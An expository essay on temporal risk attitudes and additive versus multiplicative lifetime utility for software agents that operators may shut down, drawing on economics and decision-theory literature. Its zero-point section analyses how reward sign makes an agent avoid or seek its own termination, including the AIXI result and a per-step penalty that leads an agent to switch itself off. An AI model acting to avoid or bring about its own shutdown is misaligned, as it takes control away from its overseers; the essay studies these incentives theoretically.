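# Risk attitudes over time in agents that may be shut down: additive and multiplicative lifetime utility

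## What does it mean to be averse to risk over time?

An agent is temporally risk-averse if it prefers a mixture of good and bad periods to a gamble on whether all the periods will be good or all bad. An agent that prefers the gamble is temporally risk-seeking, and one that finds the two equally good is temporally risk-neutral. The idea comes from decision analysis in the 1970s. Economists later applied it to human mortality, since people decide how much to save, or how dangerous a job to take, without knowing how long they will live.

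A software agent that its operators can switch off is in a formally similar position. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are forced to stop when their resources run out. It finds that this constraint can push an agent towards risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and away from what the person who commissioned it wants.

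### An agent that may not reach its next step

The usual model of an agent that works in steps is a loop, as set out in Sargent and Stachurski's *Dynamic Programming* (2024). The agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state then changes and the loop starts again. The period value, vₜ, is what the agent gains in period t while it is still running. Zero on this scale means gaining nothing, as is the case after shutdown.

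Where zero falls on the scale of period values can affect the agent's decisions. *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* (Armstrong and Buescu, 2019) uses the term "adequacy level" for the income at which a pensioner would be indifferent between living longer and dying. A period value of zero is the equivalent for the agent, which would rather be off than run through a period of negative value. Suppose lifetime utility is a plain sum of period values, and we add the same constant to each. Armstrong and Buescu point out that this changes no decision if the agent cannot influence when it stops. If it can, the constant changes how much it will give up to keep running.

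The termination hazard hₜ is the probability that shutdown comes in period t, given that the agent was still running when the period began. If the agent collects vₜ only when it survives period t, its chance of collecting it is the survival probability

Sₜ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

With a constant hazard of 10% per period, and no other limit on its run, the agent completes nine periods on average. More than half of all runs end within seven periods, but about one in ten completes 22 or more. In continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate μ(t), and the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds).

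Each run therefore produces a list of period values that are all zero from some point on. Lifetime utility, U, assigns one number to the whole list. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average U, weighting each possible run by its probability. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. In the textbook definition, an agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent lies below the lottery's average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

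"Risk-averse" describes an agent's choices and implies nothing about feelings such as fear. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* likewise treats risk attitudes as dispositions to decide in certain ways under uncertainty. "Prefers" and "dislikes" also describe only choices when applied to an agent.

### Richard's two-period test

Comparing a certainty equivalent with an average is a sound test of risk aversion only if the scale is meaningful. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) illustrates this with office temperatures. Someone who prefers a certain 40°F to an even chance of 30°F or 60°F has accepted less than the average of 45°F, but it is doubtful that this shows risk aversion, because the Fahrenheit scale has no special standing. The same doubt applies to tasks completed, points scored or any other measure of an agent's output.

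Scott Richard got round the difficulty in 1975, in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, with a comparison that needs only a better and a worse outcome in each period. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, restates it for someone who lives for two periods. A fair coin decides between two sequences:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
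|---|---|---|
| Mixed | high, then low | low, then high |
| Matched | high, then high | low, then low |

Both lotteries give an even chance of the high outcome in each period, and they differ only in how the outcomes of the two periods are paired. A temporally risk-averse agent chooses the mixed lottery, a temporally risk-seeking agent chooses the matched one, and a neutral agent is indifferent. Aumann describes the risk-averse choice as a preference for hedging, since in the mixed lottery a loss in one period always comes with a gain in the other.

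Later work often calls this attitude "correlation aversion". Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, show where it comes from using a lottery that pays €10 or €5 with equal chances at each of two dates. One way to value the pair of payments is to replace each date's gamble with its certainty equivalent and then add up over time. Anyone who does this must be indifferent between the mixed and the matched lottery, because the gamble at each date is the same in both. The other way is to value each complete sequence first and then account for the risk. The matched lottery's outcomes then differ greatly in value, while the mixed lottery's are close together, so a person's attitude to risk can affect which lottery they prefer.

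Rohde and Yu had subjects value the lotteries one at a time, so nobody had to compare the two kinds directly. On average, subjects disliked positive correlation between dates and liked negative correlation. But depending on the measure, 21–31% were correlation-seeking and 29–46% were neutral. Most subjects also treated positive and negative correlation differently, which no agent that maximises the expectation of a fixed lifetime utility would do. The test therefore works better as a definition for such an agent than as a description of people.

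The choice in Richard's test translates directly into a property of U. Write H for the high period value and L for the low one. The agent prefers the mixed lottery exactly when

U(H, H) + U(L, L) − U(H, L) − U(L, H) < 0.

The left-hand side equals the cross-derivative ∂²U/∂v₁∂v₂ integrated over all pairs of values between L and H. If the cross-derivative is negative everywhere, the agent picks the mixed lottery for every H and L. Bommier therefore defines temporal risk aversion as a negative cross-derivative for every pair of distinct dates, temporal risk neutrality as a zero cross-derivative, and temporal risk seeking (which he calls "proneness") as a positive one. A negative cross-derivative means that an extra unit of value in one period adds less to lifetime utility when the other period has more value.

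An agent's preferences over two periods are enough to classify its attitude to risk over time, even if it runs for many periods. Aumann proves that an agent that prefers to hedge between one pair of periods prefers to hedge between every other pair. The proof assumes that the agent's ranking of sure outcomes within any pair does not depend on what happens in the remaining periods.

### Why shutdown is the clearest case

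Temporal risk aversion matters most for risks with lasting consequences. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, characterises correlation aversion as aversion to risks that persist through time. A bad investment is one example, since it lowers what a person can spend for years. Death is a more extreme example because, as Bommier observes, a person who dies at a given date is in the "death state" at all later dates.

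If an agent has two periods ahead of it, each worth v, and an even chance of being shut down before the first, its possible sequences are (v, v) and (0, 0). This is Richard's matched lottery with a low outcome of zero. A later shutdown can produce (v, 0), but shutdown cannot produce (0, v) because the agent does not come back.

A longer example shows how much this matters. Suppose one agent has at most ten periods and faces a 10% hazard of shutdown in each. Operators pause and restart a second agent, which has the same chance of running in each period (90% in period one, 81% in period two and so on), but an independent draw determines whether it runs each time.

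| Over ten periods | Permanent shutdown | Independent pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of periods run | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Chance of running in all ten | 35% | 0.3% |
| Chance of running in none | 10% | 0.004% |

The two agents face the same odds in each period, but permanent shutdown makes complete success a hundred times more likely and complete failure more than two thousand times more likely. No other arrangement with the same odds in each period could make the periods more strongly correlated, because an agent that is running in period ten must have run in all nine before it. If every running period is worth the same positive amount, a temporally risk-averse agent would choose the pauses, a risk-seeking agent would choose the threat of permanent shutdown, and a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent.

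### Length risk and timing risk

Writers also use "risk over time" for two other kinds of uncertainty, and an agent's attitude to them need not match its choice in Richard's test.

Length risk is uncertainty about how many periods the agent will run. For example, replacing five certain periods with an even chance of two or eight adds length risk without changing the average. Bommier (2006) showed in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* that the standard economic model of the life cycle makes the strong assumption that people are neutral towards this risk. That assumption does not seem to fit most people. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015) reports a survey of the US population in which roughly 75% of respondents were not neutral about the length of their lives.

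Aversion to length risk is closely related to Richard's test. Suppose all periods are equally valuable, the agent does not discount the future, and its lifetime utility depends only on the total it accumulates. Bommier shows that such an agent is averse to length risk exactly when it is temporally risk-averse. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, treat aversion to length risk as a separate quantity from impatience, because discounting can otherwise be mistaken for it.

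Timing risk is uncertainty about when a single reward arrives. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) studies lotteries with a fixed prize and a random date. An agent that maximises expected discounted utility must like this kind of risk, but almost all the subjects in the paper's experiment violated that prediction.

An agent that adds up its period values, multiplying each by 0.9 for every period of delay, can show three different risk attitudes.

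- In Richard's test it is indifferent, as any agent that adds up period values is.
- It dislikes length risk. With one unit of value per period, five certain periods are worth 3.69 to it, and an even chance of two or eight is worth 3.42, because the later periods count for less.
- It likes timing risk. A reward of one unit in period five is worth 0.59, and the same reward with an even chance of arriving in period two or period eight is worth 0.62, because an early arrival gains more than a late one loses.

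To call this agent "risk-averse over time" without saying which risk would tell us very little.

### Curvature within a period

An agent's attitude to gambles within a single period is also separate from its attitude to risk over time. Suppose the value of a period is the square root of the number of tasks the agent completes in it, so each further task adds less value than the one before. Let a high period contain nine tasks (value 3) and a low period one task (value 1), and let V be the sum of the two periods' values. Consider three agents that differ only in how their lifetime utility depends on V.

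| Lifetime utility | Mixed lottery | Matched lottery | Sure V as good as the matched lottery | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √V | 2 | 1.93 | 3.73 | averse |
| V | 4 | 4 | 4 | neutral |
| V² | 16 | 20 | 4.47 | seeking |

The mixed lottery always gives a V of 4, so any difference between the agents comes from how they value the matched lottery. All three agents prefer a larger V, so they rank sure sequences in the same order. They are also all cautious within a single period. If one period is fixed at one task and the other offers a choice between five tasks for certain and an even chance of one or nine, all three take the five, including the agent that seeks risk over its lifetime.

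The cross-derivative explains why. Let u turn tasks x into period value and let φ turn the total V into lifetime utility, so that U = φ(u(x₁) + u(x₂)). Then

∂²U/∂x₁∂x₂ = φ″(V) · u′(x₁) · u′(x₂).

Both u′ terms are positive, so the sign depends on φ″ alone. The curvature of u, which is u″, does not appear.

In 1974, Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman required that two agents rank sure outcomes identically before either could be called more risk-averse. *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni 1981) builds on this requirement. Changing the curvature of u violates it, because the agent then ranks sure sequences differently as well as accepting different gambles, whereas changing the curvature of φ leaves the ranking of sure sequences intact. Bommier complains that economists writing about uncertain lifetimes had discussed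 "risk aversion" for years while varying only the curvature of u.

Armstrong and Buescu call the curvature of u "satiation" and reserve "risk aversion" for the curvature of φ. They argue that, in this sense, the standard additive model does not represent risk aversion. Their conclusion depends on measuring risk on the scale given by the sum of period values. If risk is measured in money or tasks instead, the additive agent in the table does look risk-averse. Aumann's work gives a reason to prefer the sum. When an agent's ranking of sure sequences can be represented by adding up period values, that ranking alone fixes the scale, without market prices or observations of how the agent gambles.

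## Why is a sum of period values neutral about risk over time?

Most economic models of an uncertain lifetime add up period values, weighting each one by the chance of living to receive it. The method comes from *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965). *Annuities and Individual Welfare* lists the main assumptions: the consumer maximises expected utility, lifetime utility is separable over time, the date of death is the only uncertainty, and the consumer does not want to leave a bequest. An agent with an off switch fits this description if it plans its period values in advance and gives no weight to anything after shutdown.

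### From an uncertain end to a weighted sum

Let T be the number of periods the agent completes, and let αₜ be the weight it puts on period t. Without discounting, every αₜ equals 1. In the additive form, a run of T periods has lifetime utility

U = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_T v_T.

The agent does not know T, so it does not know where this sum stops. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, handles this with an indicator that equals 1 while the person is alive and 0 afterwards. If Aₜ is the indicator for surviving period t, the sum can run over all periods, because the terms after shutdown are zero:

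U = Σ αₜ vₜ Aₜ.

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when its terms are correlated. The expectation of Aₜ is the survival probability Sₜ. Therefore

E[U] = Σ Sₜ αₜ vₜ.

In continuous time, Bommier gets the same result by integrating by parts. If d(T) is the probability density of the end date and S(t) is the probability of surviving to t, then ∫ d(T) U(T) dT = ∫ S(t) α(t) v(t) dt.

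For example, suppose an agent has three periods worth 4, 2 and 6, does not discount, and faces a 10% hazard in each. Its run ends after zero, one, two or three periods with probabilities of 10%, 9%, 8.1% and 72.9%, giving totals of 0, 4, 6 and 12. The expected total is 9.594. Weighting each period by its survival probability gives the same answer: 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 6 = 9.594.

The calculation by period uses only the chance of reaching each period, whereas the calculation by run uses the probability of every complete history. With a sum, the two always agree, so how good and bad periods are combined within a run can't affect the agent's choice.

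This remains true if the agent is unsure of the hazard, as in Milevsky's model. Suppose it thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 20% in every period. Its chance of surviving ten periods is 55%, compared with 35% under a known hazard of 10%. For each period, the additive agent averages the survival probabilities under the two possible hazards, and its doubt about the hazard has no further effect.

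### Indifference in Richard's test

With a high value H and a low value L, the additive agent values the mixed lottery in Richard's test at

½(α₁H + α₂L) + ½(α₁L + α₂H)

and the matched lottery at

½(α₁H + α₂H) + ½(α₁L + α₂L).

Both equal ½(α₁ + α₂)(H + L), so the agent is indifferent between them for any weights. For the same reason, permanent shutdown and independent pauses in the earlier ten-period example are each worth 5.9v to an agent that does not discount and gains v in every period it runs.

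An agent that sums period values is indifferent to risk about the length of its life if every period has the same value and it does not discount. In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, Barro and Friedman (1977) derive the expected utility of such a consumer as the mean length of life multiplied by the value of one period, v. Ten certain periods are therefore worth 10v, as are an even chance of zero or 20 periods (½ × 0 + ½ × 20v) and a 1% chance of 1,000 periods with zero otherwise.

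This neutrality holds only if the period values stay the same when the length of the lifetime changes. Barro and Friedman also consider a consumer who learns at birth how long they will live and has a fixed stock of wealth to spread over that time. An agent with a fixed computing budget has the same problem. Suppose it has 100 units, spends them evenly across its periods, and gets a value in each period equal to the square root of what it spends.

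| Length known at the start | Spending per period | Period value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 10 | 3.16 | 31.6 |
| 4 periods | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 16 periods | 6.25 | 2.5 | 40 |

An even chance of four or 16 periods gives an average total utility of 30, which is less than the total from ten certain periods, so the agent prefers the certain ten. Its lifetime utility is still a plain sum. It dislikes the gamble because in a short run it spends a lot in each period, and extra spending adds little when spending is already high.

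### Additive independence

The sum in the derivation above assumes additive independence, which means that the agent cares only about the chances of each period's outcomes, not about how outcomes in different periods are statistically related. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defines additive independence as indifference between certain pairs of gambles, and proves that an agent with this indifference has an additive utility function.

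With two periods the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that, for every v₁ and v₂, the agent is indifferent between

- an even chance of (v₁, v₂) or (0, 0), and
- an even chance of (v₁, 0) or (0, v₂).

Expected utility then requires U(v₁, v₂) + U(0, 0) = U(v₁, 0) + U(0, v₂). If we set U(0, 0) to zero, lifetime utility is a function of v₁ alone plus a function of v₂ alone. An expected-utility agent that is always indifferent in Richard's test must therefore have an additive lifetime utility. The theorem allows a different function for every period, while Yaari's model requires these functions to differ only by a discount weight.

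Expected utility sums over the possible end dates, weighting each by its probability, and this sum requires no assumption about how periods combine. *Ordinal Preferences and Uncertain Lifetimes* (1978) builds a theory of this kind, in which each possible date of death has its own utility function for the consumption stream and the person ranks streams by adding these utilities across dates. The paper argues that the theory is reasonable only if the chance of survival does not depend much on past consumption. Likewise, an agent whose actions alter its hazard cannot compare its plans using one fixed set of survival probabilities and has to work out Sₜ separately for each plan.

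Additive independence is a reasonable assumption when an agent does many separate jobs. If it answers queries from different customers, a correct answer on Tuesday is worth the same whether or not Monday's answer was correct. An operator that runs many agents has a further reason to accept it. If 1,000 copies of the agent with ten possible periods and a 10% hazard face independent shutdowns, together they complete about 5,860 periods on average, with a standard deviation of about 120, or 2%. The operator can be almost certain that the total will be close to this average, so it has little reason to give up expected output to make any one run less risky.

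Both arguments can fail. If one switch stops all 1,000 copies at the same moment, the standard deviation is about 3,800 periods instead of 120, and the average no longer describes what the operator is likely to get. The value of one period's work may also depend on what was done in other periods, which a sum of separately valued periods leaves out. When work has stages, a later stage can be worth more if the earlier ones have gone well, since a bridge that is nine-tenths built has much less than nine-tenths of the value of a finished one. Earlier success can also make later work worth less, as when a file is already safe and a second copy adds little.

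Bommier and Villeneuve trace the standard model to three assumptions: time consistency, independence from past history, and additivity. They find additivity the least compelling, and construct a wider class of preferences in which an agent still plans consistently and ignores its past but need not add up period values. They also test the additive model against estimates of how much extra pay workers of different ages require for dangerous jobs. With average discount rates of 3–7%, it explains at most 58% of the variation with age, compared with more than 95% for the wider class. This poor fit is a serious weakness in a description of people, as is the finding that most survey respondents were not neutral about longevity risk. These results matter less when a designer is choosing a lifetime utility for an agent, because that choice depends on whether the agent's tasks are separate and its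 runs independent.

### What discounting does to length risk

If the agent multiplies the value of each period by a factor β for every period of delay and faces a constant hazard h, the weight on period t is (β(1 − h))ᵗ. In Bommier's equivalent rule for continuous time, the additive agent's total discount rate is the hazard plus its rate of time preference. A higher hazard at one date raises the discount rate at that date by the same amount and leaves it unchanged at all other dates.

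Hazard and time preference enter this weight in the same way, but only time preference changes the agent's attitude to length risk. An agent with β = 1 and a 10% hazard is still indifferent between ten certain periods and an even chance of zero or 20. For an agent with β below 1, a certain run of T periods at constant value v is worth

W(T) = v(β + β² + … + βᵀ) = vβ(1 − βᵀ)/(1 − β).

When v is positive, each extra period adds less than the one before, so W is concave in T. With β = 0.9 and v = 1, ten periods are worth 5.86 and 20 are worth 7.91. An even chance of zero or 20 periods is therefore worth only 3.95, the same as about 5.5 certain periods.

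The effect can be large. A run that never ends is worth only 9 to this agent, so an even chance of running forever or not at all is worth 4.5. The agent therefore prefers seven certain periods, which are worth 4.70.

None of this makes the agent temporally risk-averse, since it is still indifferent in Richard's test. It is also risk-neutral over discounted length, so it is indifferent between two lotteries with the same average of β + β² + … + βᵀ. Bommier and Villeneuve use a measure of aversion to length risk that is zero for every additive agent, with or without discounting. The same discounting agent is averse to length risk when length is counted in ordinary periods, and both descriptions are correct because they measure length on different scales.

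### What discounting does to timing risk

A single reward v that arrives at date T is worth vβᵀ, which is convex in T. An agent with β = 0.9 values a reward of 1 at 0.35 if it arrives in period 10, and at 0.56 if it is equally likely to arrive immediately or in period 20. The agent is indifferent between this gamble and receiving the reward for certain at about date 5.5.

The same figure of 5.5 appeared in the example about length because W(T) is a constant minus a multiple of βᵀ. Shutdown at T takes away the value that would have followed, so it works like a loss that arrives at T. An agent that likes uncertainty about the date of a gain must dislike uncertainty about the date of a loss. Discounting therefore makes an agent that wants to keep running averse to length risk and fond of timing risk, both through the same function βᵀ.

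The liking for timing risk is hard to remove. DeJarnette and colleagues consider applying a function φ to the discounted value, so that a reward v at date t has utility φ(βᵗv). Pan (2022), in *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries*, shows that an expected-utility agent dislikes timing risk exactly when its utility is concave in the date. A sufficiently concave φ makes utility concave in the date, but it has a drawback.

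Aversion to timing risk conflicts with a property that DeJarnette and colleagues call stochastic impatience. Suppose one coin toss gives either 10 now or 2 in period 20, and another gives either 2 now or 10 in period 20. A stochastically impatient agent chooses the first toss, which pairs the larger reward with the earlier date. This seems a natural way for an impatient agent to choose.

To see why, let r = −ln β and g(z) = φ(eᶻ), so that U = g(ln v − rt). Differentiating gives

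∂²U/∂t² = r²g″ and ∂²U/∂v∂t = −(r/v)g″.

Aversion to timing risk requires a negative g″. Stochastic impatience requires the cross-derivative to be zero or negative, which rules out a negative g″, so no choice of φ gives the agent both properties. Pan finds that an expected-utility agent can have both if its discount rate rises with delay, but the agent may then switch its preference between two rewards when both are delayed further.

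### Stationary preferences that allow aversion to timing risk

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) keeps ordinary discounting for rewards with known dates and changes how the agent treats rewards with random dates. Its main axiom, stationarity, requires that an agent that prefers one dated reward to another still prefers it when the same independent delay is added to both, even if the delay is random.

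Together with continuity and a preference for larger and earlier rewards, stationarity implies that the agent values a reward x at a random date T as

V(x, T) = u(x) · exp(−rΦ(T)).

Φ(T) is the certain date that the agent finds exactly as good as T. Stationarity makes it additive, so that Φ(T + D) = Φ(T) + Φ(D) for any independent delay D. Mu and colleagues prove that every such Φ is a weighted average of terms of the form

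Kₐ(T) = (1/a) ln E[exp(aT)],

where the limit at a = 0 is the ordinary average of T. Each Kₐ is additive because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

For β = 0.9, r is about 0.105. Three choices of Φ lead to different valuations of an even chance of receiving a reward now or in period 20:

| Φ | Equally good certain date | Attitude to timing risk |
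|---|---|---|
| Kₐ with a = −r | 5.5 | seeking |
| Kₐ with a = 0 | 10 | neutral |
| Kₐ with a = r | 14.5 | averse |

All three agents discount a reward with a certain date by a factor of 0.9 per period. The risk-seeking agent is the standard one that maximises expected discounted utility. The risk-averse agent ranks lotteries by u(x)/E[exp(rT)]. This is equivalent to maximising the expectation of −exp(rT)/u(x), so the agent can satisfy the independence axiom, but only by giving up stochastic impatience. For example, if u(x) = x, it chooses whichever of the two coin tosses above may leave it waiting until period 20 for the reward of 10.

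Averaging different Kₐ terms allows more varied behaviour. Mu and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $1,000 in one day to a lottery that pays it immediately with 99% probability and after 100 days otherwise. The same person might prefer a 1% chance of immediate payment, with a 100-day wait otherwise, to a certain wait of 99 days. The average delay is the same within each pair, so an agent that is always averse to risk over time, or always seeks it, would not make both choices. If Φ is the average of K₁ and K₋₁, the first gamble is as good as a certain wait of about 48 days, which is worse than waiting one day, and the second is as good as a certain wait of about 52 days, which is better than waiting 99.

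Such mixed attitudes are common. In one version of the experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues, only 2.9% of subjects chose the random date on all five questions, and only 12.4% chose the certain date on all five. But an agent whose Φ averages several different Kₐ terms violates the independence axiom. The theorem by Mu and colleagues also covers only a single reward, so it does not provide a way to value a run with rewards in many periods.

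### Why the zero point matters

Adding a constant to lifetime utility never changes the choices of an agent that maximises its expectation. Adding a constant k to every period value can change them, because a longer run then collects k more times. Without discounting,

Σ Sₜ(vₜ + k) = Σ Sₜvₜ + k × (expected number of periods).

The extra term affects a choice only if the agent can influence when it stops, and k then acts as a bonus or a charge for every period it expects to run. Take an agent that can stop after one period or continue for ten:

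| Reward per period | Stop after one | Run for ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −10 | stop |
| −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| −1 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 10 | run |

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general result of this kind for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can sum to less than one, and the paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die and observe nothing more. After death, its reward is always zero.

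An action that is certain to end the agent's existence immediately gives a total of zero. If all rewards are positive, every alternative has a higher expected total, so the agent avoids such an action whenever it has an alternative. If all rewards are negative, every alternative has a lower expected total, so the agent takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting a large enough constant from positive rewards makes them all negative, which turns an agent that avoids termination into one that seeks it. Multiplying rewards by a positive number has no such effect because it does not change their signs.

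A designer can cause this reversal by accident. Subtracting one point per step is a natural way to make an agent finish quickly, but if the reward for finishing is smaller than the total penalty for the steps required, the agent scores higher by switching itself off.

The zero point does not affect neutrality in Richard's test. Without discounting, it does not affect neutrality to length risk either, because adding k to each period's value changes the expected total by 10k for both ten certain periods and an even chance of zero or 20. With discounting, the zero point can reverse the agent's attitude to length risk. At β = 0.9, an agent with a period value of +1 prefers the ten certain periods. If the period value is −1, the agent prefers the gamble, because it is worth −3.95 and the ten certain periods are worth −5.86.

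## How does a multiplicative form produce aversion or seeking?

Additive independence implies that an agent is indifferent in Richard's test. Utility independence is a weaker condition that allows aversion and seeking. Period 1 is utility independent of period 2 if the agent's preferences between gambles on period 1 are the same whatever value period 2 has.

An agent that gets credit only for completing ten tasks over two periods violates this condition. If the other period contributes nine tasks, the agent prefers one certain task to an even chance of two or none. If the other period contributes eight, the agent prefers the gamble, because only the gamble can bring the total to ten.

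### From utility independence to a product

Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, proved that if utility independence holds in both directions, lifetime utility has only one constant left to choose. Let u₁ = U(v₁, 0) be the lifetime utility of a run that has value only in period 1, let u₂ = U(0, v₂), and set U(0, 0) to zero. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. Changing the value of period 2 can therefore only stretch and shift the agent's utility for period 1:

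U(v₁, v₂) = f(v₂) · u₁ + u₂.

The same argument with the periods exchanged gives U(v₁, v₂) = g(v₁) · u₂ + u₁. Equating the two expressions and rearranging,

(f(v₂) − 1)/u₂ = (g(v₁) − 1)/u₁.

The left side depends only on v₂ and the right side only on v₁, so both must equal a constant, K. Hence U = u₁ + u₂ + Ku₁u₂, which is the same as

1 + KU = (1 + Ku₁)(1 + Ku₂).

With more periods, the right-hand side has one factor for each. Decision analysts call this the Keeney–Raiffa form. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) shows that lifetime utility over three or more periods is either additive (K = 0) or multiplicative if at least one period is utility independent of all the others and the agent's trade-offs between sure values in that period and in any other do not depend on the remaining periods. An interviewer can check such conditions. Keeney found that utility independence held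 for a hospital nurse who ordered blood and had to weigh running short against letting stock expire.

The term Ku₁u₂ determines the result of Richard's test. If the low outcome has utility zero and the high outcome has utility u in either period, the expected utility of the matched lottery minus that of the mixed one is ½Ku². The agent is therefore temporally risk averse if K is negative and temporally risk seeking if K is positive. *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* compares three separable forms and finds temporal risk aversion only in the "negative multiplicative form".

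### The product as an exponential of the sum

A logarithm turns a product into a sum. Let S be the sum of the period values, and write K = −k so that a positive k means aversion. If each period contributes u = (1 − exp(−kv))/k, its factor 1 + Ku equals exp(−kv), and multiplying the factors gives

U = (1 − exp(−kS))/k.

For small k, this is approximately S − kS²/2, which approaches the plain sum S as k goes to zero. Because k is measured per unit of value, a designer who multiplies every period's value by 10 must divide k by 10 to leave the agent's choices unchanged.

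In Richard's test with period values of 0 and 1, the mixed lottery always gives a total of 1, and the matched lottery gives 0 or 2.

| k | Mixed lottery | Matched lottery | Sure total as good as the matched lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 3.19 | 1.43 |

Utilities can be compared only within a row, because their scale depends on k. The last column is in units of value, so it can be compared across rows.

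The value of k follows from the probability p at which an agent is indifferent between one good period for certain and a gamble that gives two good periods with probability p and none otherwise. At that point p = 1/(1 + exp(−k)), so k = ln(p/(1 − p)). For an additive agent, p is 50%. An agent with k = 1 needs a 73% chance of winning to take the gamble, while an agent with k = −1 needs only 27%.

The earlier example of permanent shutdown and independent pauses shows the effect over a longer run. Both agents have ten possible periods worth 1 each and complete 5.9 of them on average. The table gives the number of guaranteed periods that each agent finds as good as its uncertain prospect.

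| k | Permanent shutdown | Independent pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| −0.2 | 7.1 | 6.1 |

The pauses are also easier to evaluate than shutdown. Keeney shows that when outcomes in different periods are statistically independent, an agent with this utility can replace each period's gamble with its certainty equivalent. Shutdown makes later outcomes depend on earlier ones, so the agent must calculate the utility of each complete run before averaging.

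### Exponential, power and logarithmic utility

The exponential, like the earlier examples √V, V and V², has the form U = φ(S) with φ increasing. Bommier calls preferences of this form "time neutral" because they involve no discounting. A concave φ produces aversion and a convex φ produces seeking, as in the earlier examples.

If every period is worth v, a standard measure of aversion to risk about the length T of the run is −vφ″(Tv)/φ′(Tv). For the exponential, this equals kv for every T. For a power function, φ(S) = S^(1−η)/(1 − η), it equals η/T, and for φ(S) = ln(1 + S), it equals v/(1 + Tv). The last two values fall as T grows, so an agent with either function becomes less averse to this risk as its total grows.

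An agent can either add 4 to its total for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of adding 10 or nothing. The table shows the sure addition that the agent finds as good as the gamble.

| φ(S) | Nothing earned so far | 10 earned | 100 earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| √S | 2.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| ln(1 + S) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The exponential agent always takes the 4. The other two take it at the start of the run but choose the gamble once they have earned 10. For the exponential agent, with past value P and future value F, exp(−k(P + F)) = exp(−kP) · exp(−kF). The factor exp(−kP) is the same for every option, so past value can't change which option is best.

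An agent with utility √S therefore has to keep track of what it has earned. If it counts from zero at every decision, it will abandon its own plans. At the start it intends to gamble after earning 10, but once it has earned 10 it takes the certain 4. Bommier and Le Grand (2014), in *Too risk averse to purchase insurance?*, report that economists neglected the whole family because they thought it led either to this kind of inconsistency or to dependence on the past. The exponential form avoids both the inconsistency and the dependence on the past.

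Dependence on the past is sometimes acceptable, because a software agent can easily store a running total and its designer may want it to take more risks once the essential work is done. *Multiattribute risk linearity* (1993) derives a logarithmic form for decision makers whose attitude to risk in one attribute depends on the amounts of the others.

Evidence from people supports a concave φ but does not favor the exponential over other concave forms. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016) had 413 Danish adults choose between lotteries that paid money at two dates. They fitted a power function to the discounted sum and estimated η at 0.32, where zero would mean neutrality. When they set η to zero, which makes the model additive, their estimate of curvature within a single date rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Fitting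 an additive model to people who are averse to lifetime risk can therefore overstate their aversion to risk in single payments.

About 5% of the Danish sample were estimated to be neutral or seeking, far fewer than Rohde and Yu found. The method may explain part of the gap, because Andersen and colleagues predicted each person's attitude from a fitted model, which tends to understate differences between people.

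### Bommier's axioms

Bommier (2011), in *Life-Cycle Preferences Revisited*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, built a theory of choice for lives of random length from axioms. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, restate the central result with three assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
- Its preferences are stationary, so its choices about the future depend neither on the past nor on the calendar date.
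- Under certainty, its trade-off between any two dates does not depend on what happens at other dates.

The only kinds of lifetime utility that satisfy all three are the additive form with a constant discount rate and the exponential of an undiscounted sum.

Within the φ family, if past value P never affects choices, then φ(P + F) must equal a(P) + b(P)φ(F) for some functions a and b, with b positive. Dividing the second derivative with respect to F by the first gives φ″(P + F)/φ′(P + F) = φ″(F)/φ′(F) for every P. The ratio is therefore a constant, −k, which is true only for straight lines and exponentials.

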